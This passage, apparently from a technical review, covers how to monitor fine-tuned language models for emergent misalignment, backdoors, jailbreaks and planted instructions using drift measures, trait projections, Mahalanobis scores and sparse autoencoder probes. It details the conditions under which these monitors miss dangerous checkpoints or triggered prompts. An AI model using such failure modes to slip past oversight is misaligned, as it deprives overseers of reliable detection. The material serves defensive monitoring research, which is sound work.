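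Debiased CKA corrects this. It starts from dot products calculated without centring and sets the diagonals to zero, which gives tables K̃ and L̃. It then uses

H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + S_K S_L / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2 / (n − 2)) Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ] / (n(n − 3))

where S_K and S_L are the sums of all entries in K̃ and L̃, and kᵢ and lᵢ are the sums of their i-th rows. The debiased score is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) H(L, L)). For the same random data it was 0.001. It still equals 1 under a pure rotation, because it too depends only on dot products.

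Even the debiased score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Tang and colleagues ran 200 questions through seven separately trained language models, and each pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. In a larger comparison, base models and their own chat versions averaged 0.801, while unrelated pairs averaged 0.646, but one small Qwen model scored higher with an unrelated model (0.685) than with its own chat version (0.674). An operator therefore needs to know what harmless fine-tuning of the same model usually does to the score, because a score of 0.7 after fine-tuning doesn't mean that 70% of the model's representations survived.

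### Measuring the direction of drift

A developer who has fine-tuned a model several times can use principal component analysis to look for directions the runs have in common. The first principal component is the unit vector v that maximises the variance of v·Δᵢ across runs, where Δᵢ is the shift in run i. Each further component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. This method finds the main patterns of drift without anyone having to specify them in advance. It doesn't show whether a pattern is harmful, and a small but harmful shift may fall outside the components the developer keeps.

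Nghiem and colleagues found that drift was concentrated in a few directions. Across 12 shifts for each of four models, the first component explained 37% to 78% of the variance, and the first five together explained at least 96.9%. The five-component figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 12 shifts can have at most 11 components. But the first component explained far more variance than it did in simulations with random shifts of the same size.

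*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that components computed from the training prompts reconstructed activation changes on separate evaluation prompts reasonably well. A developer might therefore be able to identify the main directions of drift from the training data, though these experiments covered only LoRA fine-tuning.

The size of the drift doesn't show how much it affects behaviour. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fully fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment, translation and question answering. To estimate which parts of each model its performance depended on, they calculated how much the output would change if each internal connection were corrupted. The layers containing these parts were largely not the ones that had changed most. An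 operator who monitors only the layer with the most drift could therefore miss a layer that performance depends on.

Another option is to project the shift onto a direction chosen in advance, such as one for honesty. This can detect a small movement along that direction even when the overall shift is much larger, but it misses any movement at right angles to it.

Persona vectors are representation statistics that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 to monitor and predict changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. The vector for a trait such as "evil" is the average activation on replies that express the trait minus the average on replies that don't.

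### A monitor built on seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues compared several of these statistics as detectors of emergent misalignment. Their own monitor projects the mean shift onto seven trait directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they paired 30 questions with five instructions for the trait and five against it, which gave 150 activations for each side. They read activations at the last input token, in a layer where adding the directions strongly changed the model's replies without making them incoherent.

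The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their average activations differed in length by a factor of about 80, so the researchers divided each shift by the length of the original model's average activation.

For calibration, they fine-tuned each model with LoRA separately on insecure code, bad medical advice, mathematics problems, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests. They repeated each combination of model and dataset three times, which gave 48 runs and 624 checkpoints. At every checkpoint, the model answered 72 questions and GPT-4o graded the answers. The researchers called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the percentage of misaligned answers from the seven projections.

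They then tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. The random forests missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

The table compares this with other inputs. Ridge regression is a linear method with a penalty on large weights, and gradient boosting adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors.

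| Input to the monitor | Prediction method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
| Persona vector | Ridge regression | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of each layer's weight change | Ridge regression | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven principal components | Ridge regression | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
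| Mean-shift norm | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | Ridge regression | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | Gradient boosting | 41.9% | 2.0% | 0.975 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The choice of directions made a large difference. Seven directions for concepts such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9% on average. The directions for honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone produced as few errors as the directions for all seven traits.

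A single measure of drift can miss large differences in behavior. Two of the Llama runs moved the same distance along the main axis of drift, but the model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time after training on insecure code and 29.2% after training on misinformation. The seven projections did differ between the two runs.

The persona vector detected nearly as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits, but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. With a random forest, it flagged only 8.4% of the safe checkpoints but missed 14.7% of the dangerous ones. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the vector from Chen and colleagues' prompts and averaged its readings over 20 prompts instead of 115, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using one direction instead of seven.

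### Why the autoencoder result is weak evidence

The autoencoders in this comparison were very small. Each had 256 latents, while the activations it had to reconstruct had 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. Researchers normally use dictionaries much larger than the activation. Training each autoencoder took a few seconds and used a small sample from the original model.

They also averaged the activations over 115 prompts before passing them through the autoencoder. A latent that responds strongly to only a few prompts may be inactive on the averaged activations, so averaging could have removed the kind of signal that autoencoders are meant to find.

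Even so, the latents had an AUROC of 0.975 with gradient boosting, higher than the mean-shift norm or the principal components. They ranked the checkpoints well, but the threshold was wrong for the new datasets. The 31.8% and 41.9% miss rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a larger, well-trained dictionary could perform.

### The need for labelled dangerous runs

Every monitor in the table learned from earlier runs with known outcomes. To see how much this mattered, Nghiem and colleagues removed all the harmful-advice datasets from an enlarged calibration set and tested the monitor on advice. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed a dataset that encouraged reckless sports, it missed 68.0%. This second removal left at most three dangerous checkpoints in the calibration data for each of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint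 on those models. Mistral's calibration data still had 65 dangerous checkpoints, and the monitor missed only 1.9% on that model.

The 251 safe checkpoints are also weaker evidence about false alarms than their number suggests, because only 12 test runs stayed safe to the end. All 12 used the number sequences, which hardly changed the models. The five false alarms all came from runs that later became dangerous, so the 12 safe runs had none. If those runs were independent, that would still be consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to 22% per run.

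Those early alarms were exceptions. In the 24 dangerous runs, the monitor's first alarm came before the model crossed the 6% line in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The monitor's main benefit is that it can replace most of the behavioural testing during training, since the operator needs to test the model's answers only after an alarm.

### Using the monitor in a different setting

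The miss rate rose sharply in some settings that differed from the calibration runs. The table gives the random forest's results.

| Setting | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same models, full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B, calibrated on the four smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, calibrated on the four smaller models | 100% | 0% |
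| Qwen 2.5 14B, calibrated on its own LoRA runs | 16.4% | 0% |

Under full fine-tuning, gradient boosting did about the same, missing 21.5%. The AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93, so the main problem was the threshold. Drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within 10 steps with full fine-tuning. Lowering the alarm threshold from a predicted 6% to 3.5% would have cut the random forest's misses to 8.9%, but the researchers found this value using the test labels, which an operator wouldn't have.

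The total failure on Qwen 14B was partly due to the prediction method, since ridge regression missed 34.5%. An operator could not have predicted from the method that it would work on Phi-4 and fail on Qwen, so a new model needs its own calibration runs.

The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. It raised no alarms, probably because it measures movement away from the starting point and these models had little further to move. Recalibration didn't solve the problem, because the monitor would have flagged nearly everything if checkpoints still counted as dangerous above 6% misaligned answers. The researchers had to raise that threshold to 22% to get errors down to 21% missed and 10% wrongly flagged. The operator therefore has to test the starting model's behaviour separately.

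Small changes to the set-up matter too. When GPT-4.1 reworded the instructions that define the traits, AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984, but the share of dangerous checkpoints missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. An operator should store the exact prompts and recalibrate if they change.

### Separating harmful drift from harmless drift

Nghiem and colleagues ran a matched experiment to check whether their monitor was simply detecting fine-tuning. They took prompts about extreme sports with answers that encouraged recklessness, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They then fine-tuned each model three times on the dangerous answers and three times on the safe ones.

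After fine-tuning on the dangerous answers, 7.4% to 26.4% of the models' replies were misaligned, compared with at most 0.5% after fine-tuning on the safe ones. Without recalibration, the monitor missed six of 96 dangerous checkpoints, all close to the 6% threshold, and flagged two of 216 safe ones. These results are good evidence that the monitor responds to the content of the answers, although the two sets may also have differed in length or style.

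The next table shows the length of the seven-trait drift at the end of training, as a fraction of the length of the original model's average activation. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average of three runs.

| Model | Safe answers | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.080–0.086 | 0.225–0.236 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.178–0.182 | 0.271–0.284 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.113–0.127 | 0.381–0.400 |
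| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.401–0.426 | 0.563–0.574 |

Within each model, drift clearly separates the safe runs from the dangerous ones. But Llama drifted further on safe answers than any other model did on dangerous ones, so no single drift threshold would work for all four.

Harmless drift also grows with training. Misalignment stayed below 6% throughout fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, but an alarm based only on the main axis of drift still flagged about 69% of the checkpoints.

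They reduced these false alarms by adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and giving the alarm two more inputs, the training step and the drift per step. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice. It raised no false alarms on three of the models and flagged 2.8% of Gemma's harmless checkpoints. These results were sensitive to the alarm's threshold, which was a predicted probability of 50%. A threshold of 60% would have missed 26% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints, and a threshold of 40% would have flagged 25% of Qwen's harmless ones.

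### Evidence that drift may not follow misalignment

Rao and colleagues obtained a less encouraging result when they trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. They tracked the weights of its LoRA adapters, and at each step t compared the path five steps back with the path five steps ahead:

cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t)

where v_t is the adapter's weight vector. The value is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and 1 if they turn back completely. An earlier study had linked a sudden turn to the start of misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with a change in misalignment. Later phases had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

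This doesn't directly contradict the trait study. Rao and colleagues measured turns in the path of the weights, and a path can turn repeatedly while still leading steadily away from its start. Nghiem and colleagues instead measured how far activations had moved along chosen directions.

Their training sequence is still a useful warning, because Nghiem and colleagues mostly tested single runs that started from an aligned model. A company that repeatedly fine-tunes the same model may start a run from a version that is already partly misaligned, and the trait monitor failed in that situation.

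### Setting an alarm level from benign runs

An operator without labelled dangerous runs can still find out how much drift is normal by fine-tuning the same starting model several times on data known to be harmless. The operator can then raise an alarm when a new run drifts further than those did. These baseline runs should match the new one in training method, learning rate, number of steps and type of task.

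The operator should also test how the resulting models behave, because an ordinary dataset does not guarantee a harmless run. In Nghiem and colleagues' calibration data, nine Mistral checkpoints trained on mathematics problems exceeded the 6% line.

Because drift grows during training, each checkpoint needs a comparison with benign runs at the same step. If D_t is a run's drift at step t, and m_t and s_t are the mean and standard deviation of the other benign runs' drift at that step, the standardised drift is

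z_t = (D_t − m_t) / s_t

The operator records the highest z_t in each benign run and sets the alarm level to the largest of these values. Each run's highest value matters because a single checkpoint above the alarm level flags the run.

If the new run is harmless and comparable to the n benign ones, the probability that it exceeds all of them is about

1 / (n + 1)

The false alarm rate is therefore about 25% with three benign runs, 5% with 19, and 1% with 99. These are averages, and the true rate for a particular set of benign runs may be higher. It takes 59 runs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the same minimum that Gao calculated for harmless test cases.

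To learn how much drift a new harmless dataset might cause, the operator has to vary the dataset as well as the random seed. Nineteen runs on one dataset with different seeds would mostly measure the effect of the seed.

Benign runs can't show how many dangerous runs the alarm would miss. The control experiment suggests that a limit on total drift could work when the benign data closely resembles the new data. In the main test, however, the mean-shift norm missed 24% of dangerous checkpoints even with labelled calibration runs. This kind of alarm is best used to decide which versions need behavioural tests first, and versions that stay below the limit still need some testing.

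### Scoring single inputs

The measures so far compare versions of a model, whereas the Mahalanobis distance can measure how unusual a single input is. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes the aim of such methods as detecting that an unusual mechanism is active, with its explanation left to interpretability tools.

The basic formula is difficult to apply to a language model, because it requires the inverse of the covariance matrix. With 200 reference examples and 4,096 numbers in each activation, that inverse doesn't exist. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by using only the variance of each number. They take the change δ_ℓ between one layer and the next at the last token of the prompt, and calculate

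s_ℓ = √(Σⱼ ((δ_ℓj − μ_ℓj) / σ_ℓj)²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over 200 harmless examples. A change of 1 adds little to the score if that number usually varies by 10, but a lot if it usually varies by 0.1.

This gives one score per layer, or 28 to 48 scores. The researchers standardise them and combine them with a second Mahalanobis distance, this time using a full covariance matrix. They stabilise the matrix by shrinkage, which pulls an unreliable estimate towards a simpler one. The alarm threshold is the 90th percentile of the harmless examples' scores. To score each of these examples, they leave it out of the covariance estimate.

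The method needs no reference model or attack examples. It stays current if the operator recalibrates it after each update, which takes only 200 harmless prompts.

Min and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, in which an attacker fine-tunes a model to misbehave only when a trigger appears. It missed an average of 0.9% of triggered prompts on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.7% on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. It also flagged every instruction planted as plain text in emails and coding questions. The signal was strongest in early layers for jailbreaks, in middle layers for planted instructions, and usually in later layers for backdoors, so a monitor that read only one layer would have missed some attacks.

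False alarms are the main drawback. The threshold was meant to flag 10% of harmless prompts, but in the backdoor tests it flagged 12.5% to 15.7%. If one request in a thousand is harmful and a monitor flags 12.5% of harmless requests, only about 0.8% of the requests it flags will be harmful, even if it catches every harmful one. The calibration examples also have to come from the same kind of use as the requests being monitored, since thresholds based on general instructions didn't work for emails or questions about code.

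In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors built from many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on models fine-tuned to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers concluded that the methods may be useful when little is at stake but need improvement before anyone relies on them for serious risks.

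*MAADBench* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting anomalous actions in groups of interacting AI agents. It contains 17,180 labelled actions, and its detectors use transcripts, token counts, text embeddings and interaction graphs instead of the agents' activations. It therefore doesn't show how well representation statistics track changes in a fine-tuned model.

The monitor can miss unwanted behaviour that is already present in its normal examples, which matters for fine-tuning. Two of the 56 backdoored models that Min and colleagues tested misbehaved even without the trigger, so the 200 supposedly normal examples included the unwanted behaviour, and the monitor missed about 77% of triggered prompts. The main averages exclude both models. Including them raises the average share missed from 4.2% to 9.4% for Llama and from 1.3% to 6.8% for the larger Qwen model.

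Emergent misalignment could cause the same failure, because it mainly produces harmful answers to ordinary questions. If an operator calibrates the monitor on a model that is already misaligned, the misaligned state becomes the baseline. To detect the misalignment, the operator has to compare the model with the version before fine-tuning or test its answers.

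## Sparse autoencoders compared with probes on known targets

An operator who has labels can train a probe on a sparse autoencoder's latents instead of on the model's activations. In comparisons on more than a hundred labelled tasks, probes on activations usually did better, though there are exceptions. This result fits Peng and colleagues' advice to reserve sparse autoencoders for unknown concepts. Most of the autoencoders in these comparisons had at least 16,000 latents, so the results are stronger evidence than the trait-monitoring study's test, which used 256.

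### Turning latents into a detector

The simplest detector uses one latent and raises an alarm when its value exceeds a threshold. A k-sparse probe applies logistic regression to k latents instead. A common way to choose them is to rank each latent i by the difference between its average values in the two classes,

gᵢ = |mean(zᵢ, positive) − mean(zᵢ, negative)|

and keep the k latents with the largest differences. In the toy example with three latents, the averages before fine-tuning are (2, 2, 0) on harmful prompts and (2, 0, 0) on harmless ones. The differences are (0, 2, 0), so the method picks latent 2, and a threshold of 1 separates the prompts perfectly. After fine-tuning, latent 2 has a value of 3 on harmless prompt B and raises a false alarm, as the frozen linear probe did.

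An operator can also fit a probe to all the latents, usually with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which sets many weights to zero.

Latents could help a probe avoid exploiting accidental differences between the classes. An ordinary probe combines thousands of numbers, so it has more ways to exploit such differences than a probe limited to a few latents. The operator can also read the texts that activate each latent and judge whether the probe relies on something relevant. Latents could also help by expressing patterns that a linear probe can't. In the toy example, latent 1 responds to positive values of the first coordinate and latent 3 to negative values, so their sum is the coordinate's absolute value, which no linear function of the coordinates can compute.

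The main drawback is that the dictionary doesn't rebuild the activation exactly. If x̂ is the rebuilt activation and e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, a linear probe's score splits into

w·x + b = w·x̂ + w·e + b

The decoder is linear, so a linear probe on all the latents can reproduce w·x̂. It can recover w·e only to the extent that the latents predict it. In the toy example, the dictionary fails to reconstruct the −1 in prompt A's activation after fine-tuning, so the probe's score on the reconstruction is −1 instead of −2. The classification stays the same here, but it could change for an activation closer to the threshold.

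### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

The case for latents seems strongest when the training data is poor, because a probe then benefits most from a helpful starting point. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Their autoencoder probes used 16 or 128 latents from public dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. They compared these probes with logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

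In the main comparison, the researchers chose the method with the best validation AUROC for each task and recorded its test AUROC, once with the autoencoder probes available and once without. The difference shows how much the autoencoder probes add to the methods an operator already has. Because the researchers chose methods by validation AUROC, they did not favor an autoencoder setting that happened to do well on the test set.

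With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tested harder conditions.

| Condition | What they varied | Result for autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | Positives from 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain |
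| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Eight tasks with changed languages, names or wording | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with a single autoencoder probe.

One task with unfamiliar inputs was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English words rather than their meaning. The researchers also had a language model identify irrelevant latents in three of the failing probes. Removing them raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, much less than the probes had lost on the unfamiliar inputs. Using only a few latents didn't prevent this loss because the relevant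 latents themselves generalised poorly.

The core results held on Llama 3.1 8B. Among eight autoencoder designs released between 2023 and 2024, newer ones did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. There too, simple methods such as the difference of means detected concepts best, and autoencoders were not competitive.

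### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on unfamiliar jailbreaks. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training prompts included some disguised with four jailbreaks and some with harmful-looking text made harmless by an added instruction, such as a request to count its words. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless instructions.

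An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single sparse autoencoder latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on familiar test prompts, but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap.

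The linear probe's performance left almost no room for improvement, so this test could show only whether the autoencoders matched it. The result is still informative because the autoencoders were expected to generalise better than the probe but generalised worse. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, that the autoencoder's dictionary may lack some of the directions needed, or that the dictionary may represent accidental patterns as readily as relevant ones. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

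The probe's success also contrasts with Wang, Wei and colleagues' finding that probes for malicious requests depended on phrasing. Smith and colleagues removed formatting differences between their harmful and harmless datasets and trained the probe on disguised examples of both kinds. They also reported AUROC, whereas Wang, Wei and colleagues used a fixed threshold, so the results aren't directly comparable.

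### What remains in the reconstruction error

To test whether the dictionary discarded useful information, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations. On familiar test prompts, these probes scored only about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, they scored 0.048 lower with the public dictionary and 0.039 lower with the one trained further on chat. If these are differences in AUROC, like the study's other results, the share of harmful-harmless pairs ranked wrongly on unfamiliar prompts rose from about 0.1% to 4% or 5%. An operator who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of this loss.

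*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, provides evidence about fine-tuning itself. It examines membership inference, which means working out whether a document was in a model's training data. The researchers split each activation into the reconstruction x̂ and the error e, and trained detectors on each part. Detection was weaker on x̂ than on the full activation, but detectors on e recovered much of the lost signal. The error was more informative than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and dictionary, which covered six model families. Differences in document length, activation size and word counts did not explain the pattern.

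A monitor that reads only latents could therefore miss traces of fine-tuning present in the activations. The experiments don't show that it would miss harmful behaviour, since a model can memorise a document without behaving differently. An operator who already runs an autoencoder can check for missed traces by training a second probe on e.

A larger dictionary would probably solve only part of the problem. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separates the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. The remainder contains fewer unlearned features than the linear part, and new autoencoders trained on it do worse. A summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, suggests that larger dictionaries should eventually reduce the linear part, but that some of the remainder may not fit this kind of model.

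Training the dictionary on text from the target's domain may also help. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on 195,000 clinical questions and answers explained up to 20% more of the variance in activations than general-purpose ones. Explained variance measures how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations, not how well it detects a target. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, training on chat data only slightly reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts.

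### When pooling explains the advantage

Some results that favour sparse autoencoders compare an autoencoder probe that uses every token with an ordinary probe that uses only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much this difference matters on 60 of their tasks by training a probe on the highest value that each latent reached on any token.

| Autoencoder probe | Ordinary probes it competed with | Share of tasks the autoencoder won |
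|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Last token or attention probe | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent improvement disappeared once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

The pooling method matters because taking the maximum over a text suits latents better than raw coordinates. A latent is usually zero, so its maximum shows how strongly a feature appeared anywhere in the text, whereas a raw coordinate mixes many features and its maximum means little. An earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic slightly favoured autoencoders, but its ordinary probe used the maximum of each raw coordinate. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this worked poorly, so the comparison may have understated how well an ordinary probe can perform.

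The same question applies to the most favourable result from a large developer. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested probes on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The probes were meant to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 hand-labelled passages, false answers among about 10,000 answers to factual questions, and sentiment in about 10,000 film reviews. Their autoencoder had about 512,000 latents and was trained on 136 billion tokens, then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat.

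The autoencoder probe used each latent's highest value over the text and was trained on the 1,000 latents that differed most between the classes. It generally did better than a probe on the last token's activation. Prompted probing, which appends a question to the text and applies the probe at the end of that question, needed the fewest labelled examples. The autoencoder probe roughly matched it when examples were plentiful, and combining the two brought little further benefit.

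Sentiment was an exception. The autoencoder probe did worse than the last-token probe with little training data, but most of the gap disappeared when the autoencoder probe also used only the last token. The researchers concluded that pooling had caused the problem, probably because the last token already summarised the sentiment and the other tokens added noise.

The autoencoder probe generalised worse than the last-token probe in two of four tests of transfer from English to other languages or between single messages and conversations. Prompted probing did at least as well as the last-token probe in all four.

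Tillman and Mossing recommend autoencoder probes when an operator has enough compute to train the dictionary but not to run extra text through the model. Their results support this choice over a last-token probe, but they didn't test an attention probe, which also uses the whole text without an appended question. An operator should therefore try an attention probe before training a dictionary. They also mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods.

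### Personal information at Rakuten

The strongest evidence for autoencoder probes comes from a vendor's account of its own work. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, didn't want to train on customers' real information, so the probes had to learn from synthetic messages and work on real ones in English and Japanese.

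Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes labelled individual tokens, and the main measure was recall. The large difference between synthetic and real messages affected all the methods, but the autoencoder probe lost much less recall than the probes on raw activations. It also did better than attention probes, which Goodfire had tuned extensively. Rakuten then deployed the autoencoder probe.

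These baselines were stronger than those in several earlier favourable comparisons. Goodfire tried three types of classifier and kept the best for each input, which was a random forest for latents and boosted trees for activations. It also reported a random forest on activations to compare the inputs more directly. The best alternative was a fine-tuned DeBERTa model rather than another probe. This model, considerably smaller than Llama, matched the autoencoder probe at finding the exact boundaries of personal information and did better when finding at least half of an item counted as success.

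Goodfire suggests four reasons why its findings differ from earlier ones:

- The gap between training and real data may have been larger.
- The dictionary had eight times as many latents as the activation had numbers, while most earlier studies used a ratio of 32.
- The task required a label for each token instead of each prompt.
- Many messages were in Japanese, which Llama supports poorly.

The last explanation has some support, because the autoencoder probe did not do better on English-only data. But the comparison between languages is rough, because Goodfire used different dictionaries and, for Japanese, a different version of the model. The main dictionary had also been trained on unlabelled Japanese text, which could have helped its probe in a way that synthetic labels alone could not. That would be a benefit of the method, but the experiment didn't test this effect separately.

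This result comes from one task on private data, so it doesn't overturn the average result from 113 tasks. But it gives operators who must train on synthetic data a reason to include an autoencoder probe in their comparison. They should choose between the methods by testing them on a small labelled sample of real messages.

Goodfire's probes read a separate copy of Llama that runs alongside the main model, so fine-tuning the main model can't make them out of date. This design is useful with either kind of probe. It works for properties of the text, such as whether it contains an address, but not for changes inside the main model.

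### Dictionaries trained with labels or memory

Two 2026 methods change how the autoencoder itself learns. Malandri, Mercorio and Serino (2026), in *ProbeSAE*, continue training an existing dictionary on labelled text. They minimise

L = MSE(x, x̂) + λ‖z‖₀ + βℓ

where the first term is the average squared reconstruction error, ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents, and ℓ is the classification error of a probe on the latents. A larger β gives detection more weight. The researchers used 100,000 labelled examples for each target. The table gives AUROC on test data similar to the training data.

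| Target | Model and layer | Original dictionary | Dictionary trained with labels | Linear probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 0.813 | 0.867 | 0.806 |
| Toxicity | Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 0.809 | 0.847 | 0.803 |
| Toxicity | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 17 | 0.830 | 0.916 | 0.913 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 0.790 | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 17 | 0.712 | 0.879 | 0.888 |

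Training with labels improved every dictionary, and three of the five then came within 0.01 of the linear probe. The clear wins were on toxicity in Gemma. An encoder trained with labels is partly a nonlinear classifier, so a small neural network trained on the same 100,000 examples would be a fairer comparison than a linear probe. The method could still suit an operator who wants readable latents without losing accuracy, but it no longer has the advantage of learning without labels.

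For ClassifSAE, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2026) also trained an autoencoder with a classifier attached. They compared it mainly with other methods of explaining classifications, so their results are more relevant to readability than to whether latents detect targets better than a probe does.

The other method adds memory. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give each latent j a state that carries over from one token to the next:

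h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

Here a_j(t) is the latent's value at token t. The formula is the exponential moving average from Anthropic's jailbreak probe, with α = 1 − λ_j, except that the rate is learned separately for each latent. At the highest permitted value, λ_j = 0.999, about 70% of a state remains after 350 tokens. At λ_j = 0.99, about 3% remains.

The researchers tested whether this helps to detect instructions planted in an agent's data. They ran records of a Llama 3.3 70B agent through a smaller Gemma model, trained a probe at the end of the untrusted text, and applied it up to 350 tokens later. They included only failed attacks, so that the agent's actions wouldn't reveal whether instructions had been planted. Standard latents and the fast-changing ones detected the instructions best at first, but their accuracy later fell towards chance, while the slowest-changing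 1% of latents kept a clearer signal.

The comparison favours the slow latents because the ordinary probe had no memory. A monitor that records the highest score a probe has reached so far would also retain an early detection, without an autoencoder. The result shows that learned memory can preserve a signal in the latents, but not that it does so better than keeping the alarm on after the first detection.

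### Combinations missing from the training data

Both kinds of probe can fail when familiar concepts appear in a new combination. Suppose a model represents three concepts with two numbers. Each concept adds a vector multiplied by the concept's strength: (1, 0) for concept 1, (0, 1) for concept 2 and (−1, −1) for concept 3. The training data contains concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. On this data, a probe that checks whether the first number exceeds 0.5 detects strong cases of concept 1 perfectly. When concepts 1 and 3 appear together, the probe can miss concept 1 because concept 3 lowers the first number.

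A new input then contains concept 1 at strength 1 and concept 3 at strength 0.8. Its activation is (0.2, −0.8), and the probe misses concept 1. The activation still determines both concepts and their strengths, because no other combination of at most two concepts with positive strengths produces it. But recovering them requires a nonlinear method that uses the three directions.

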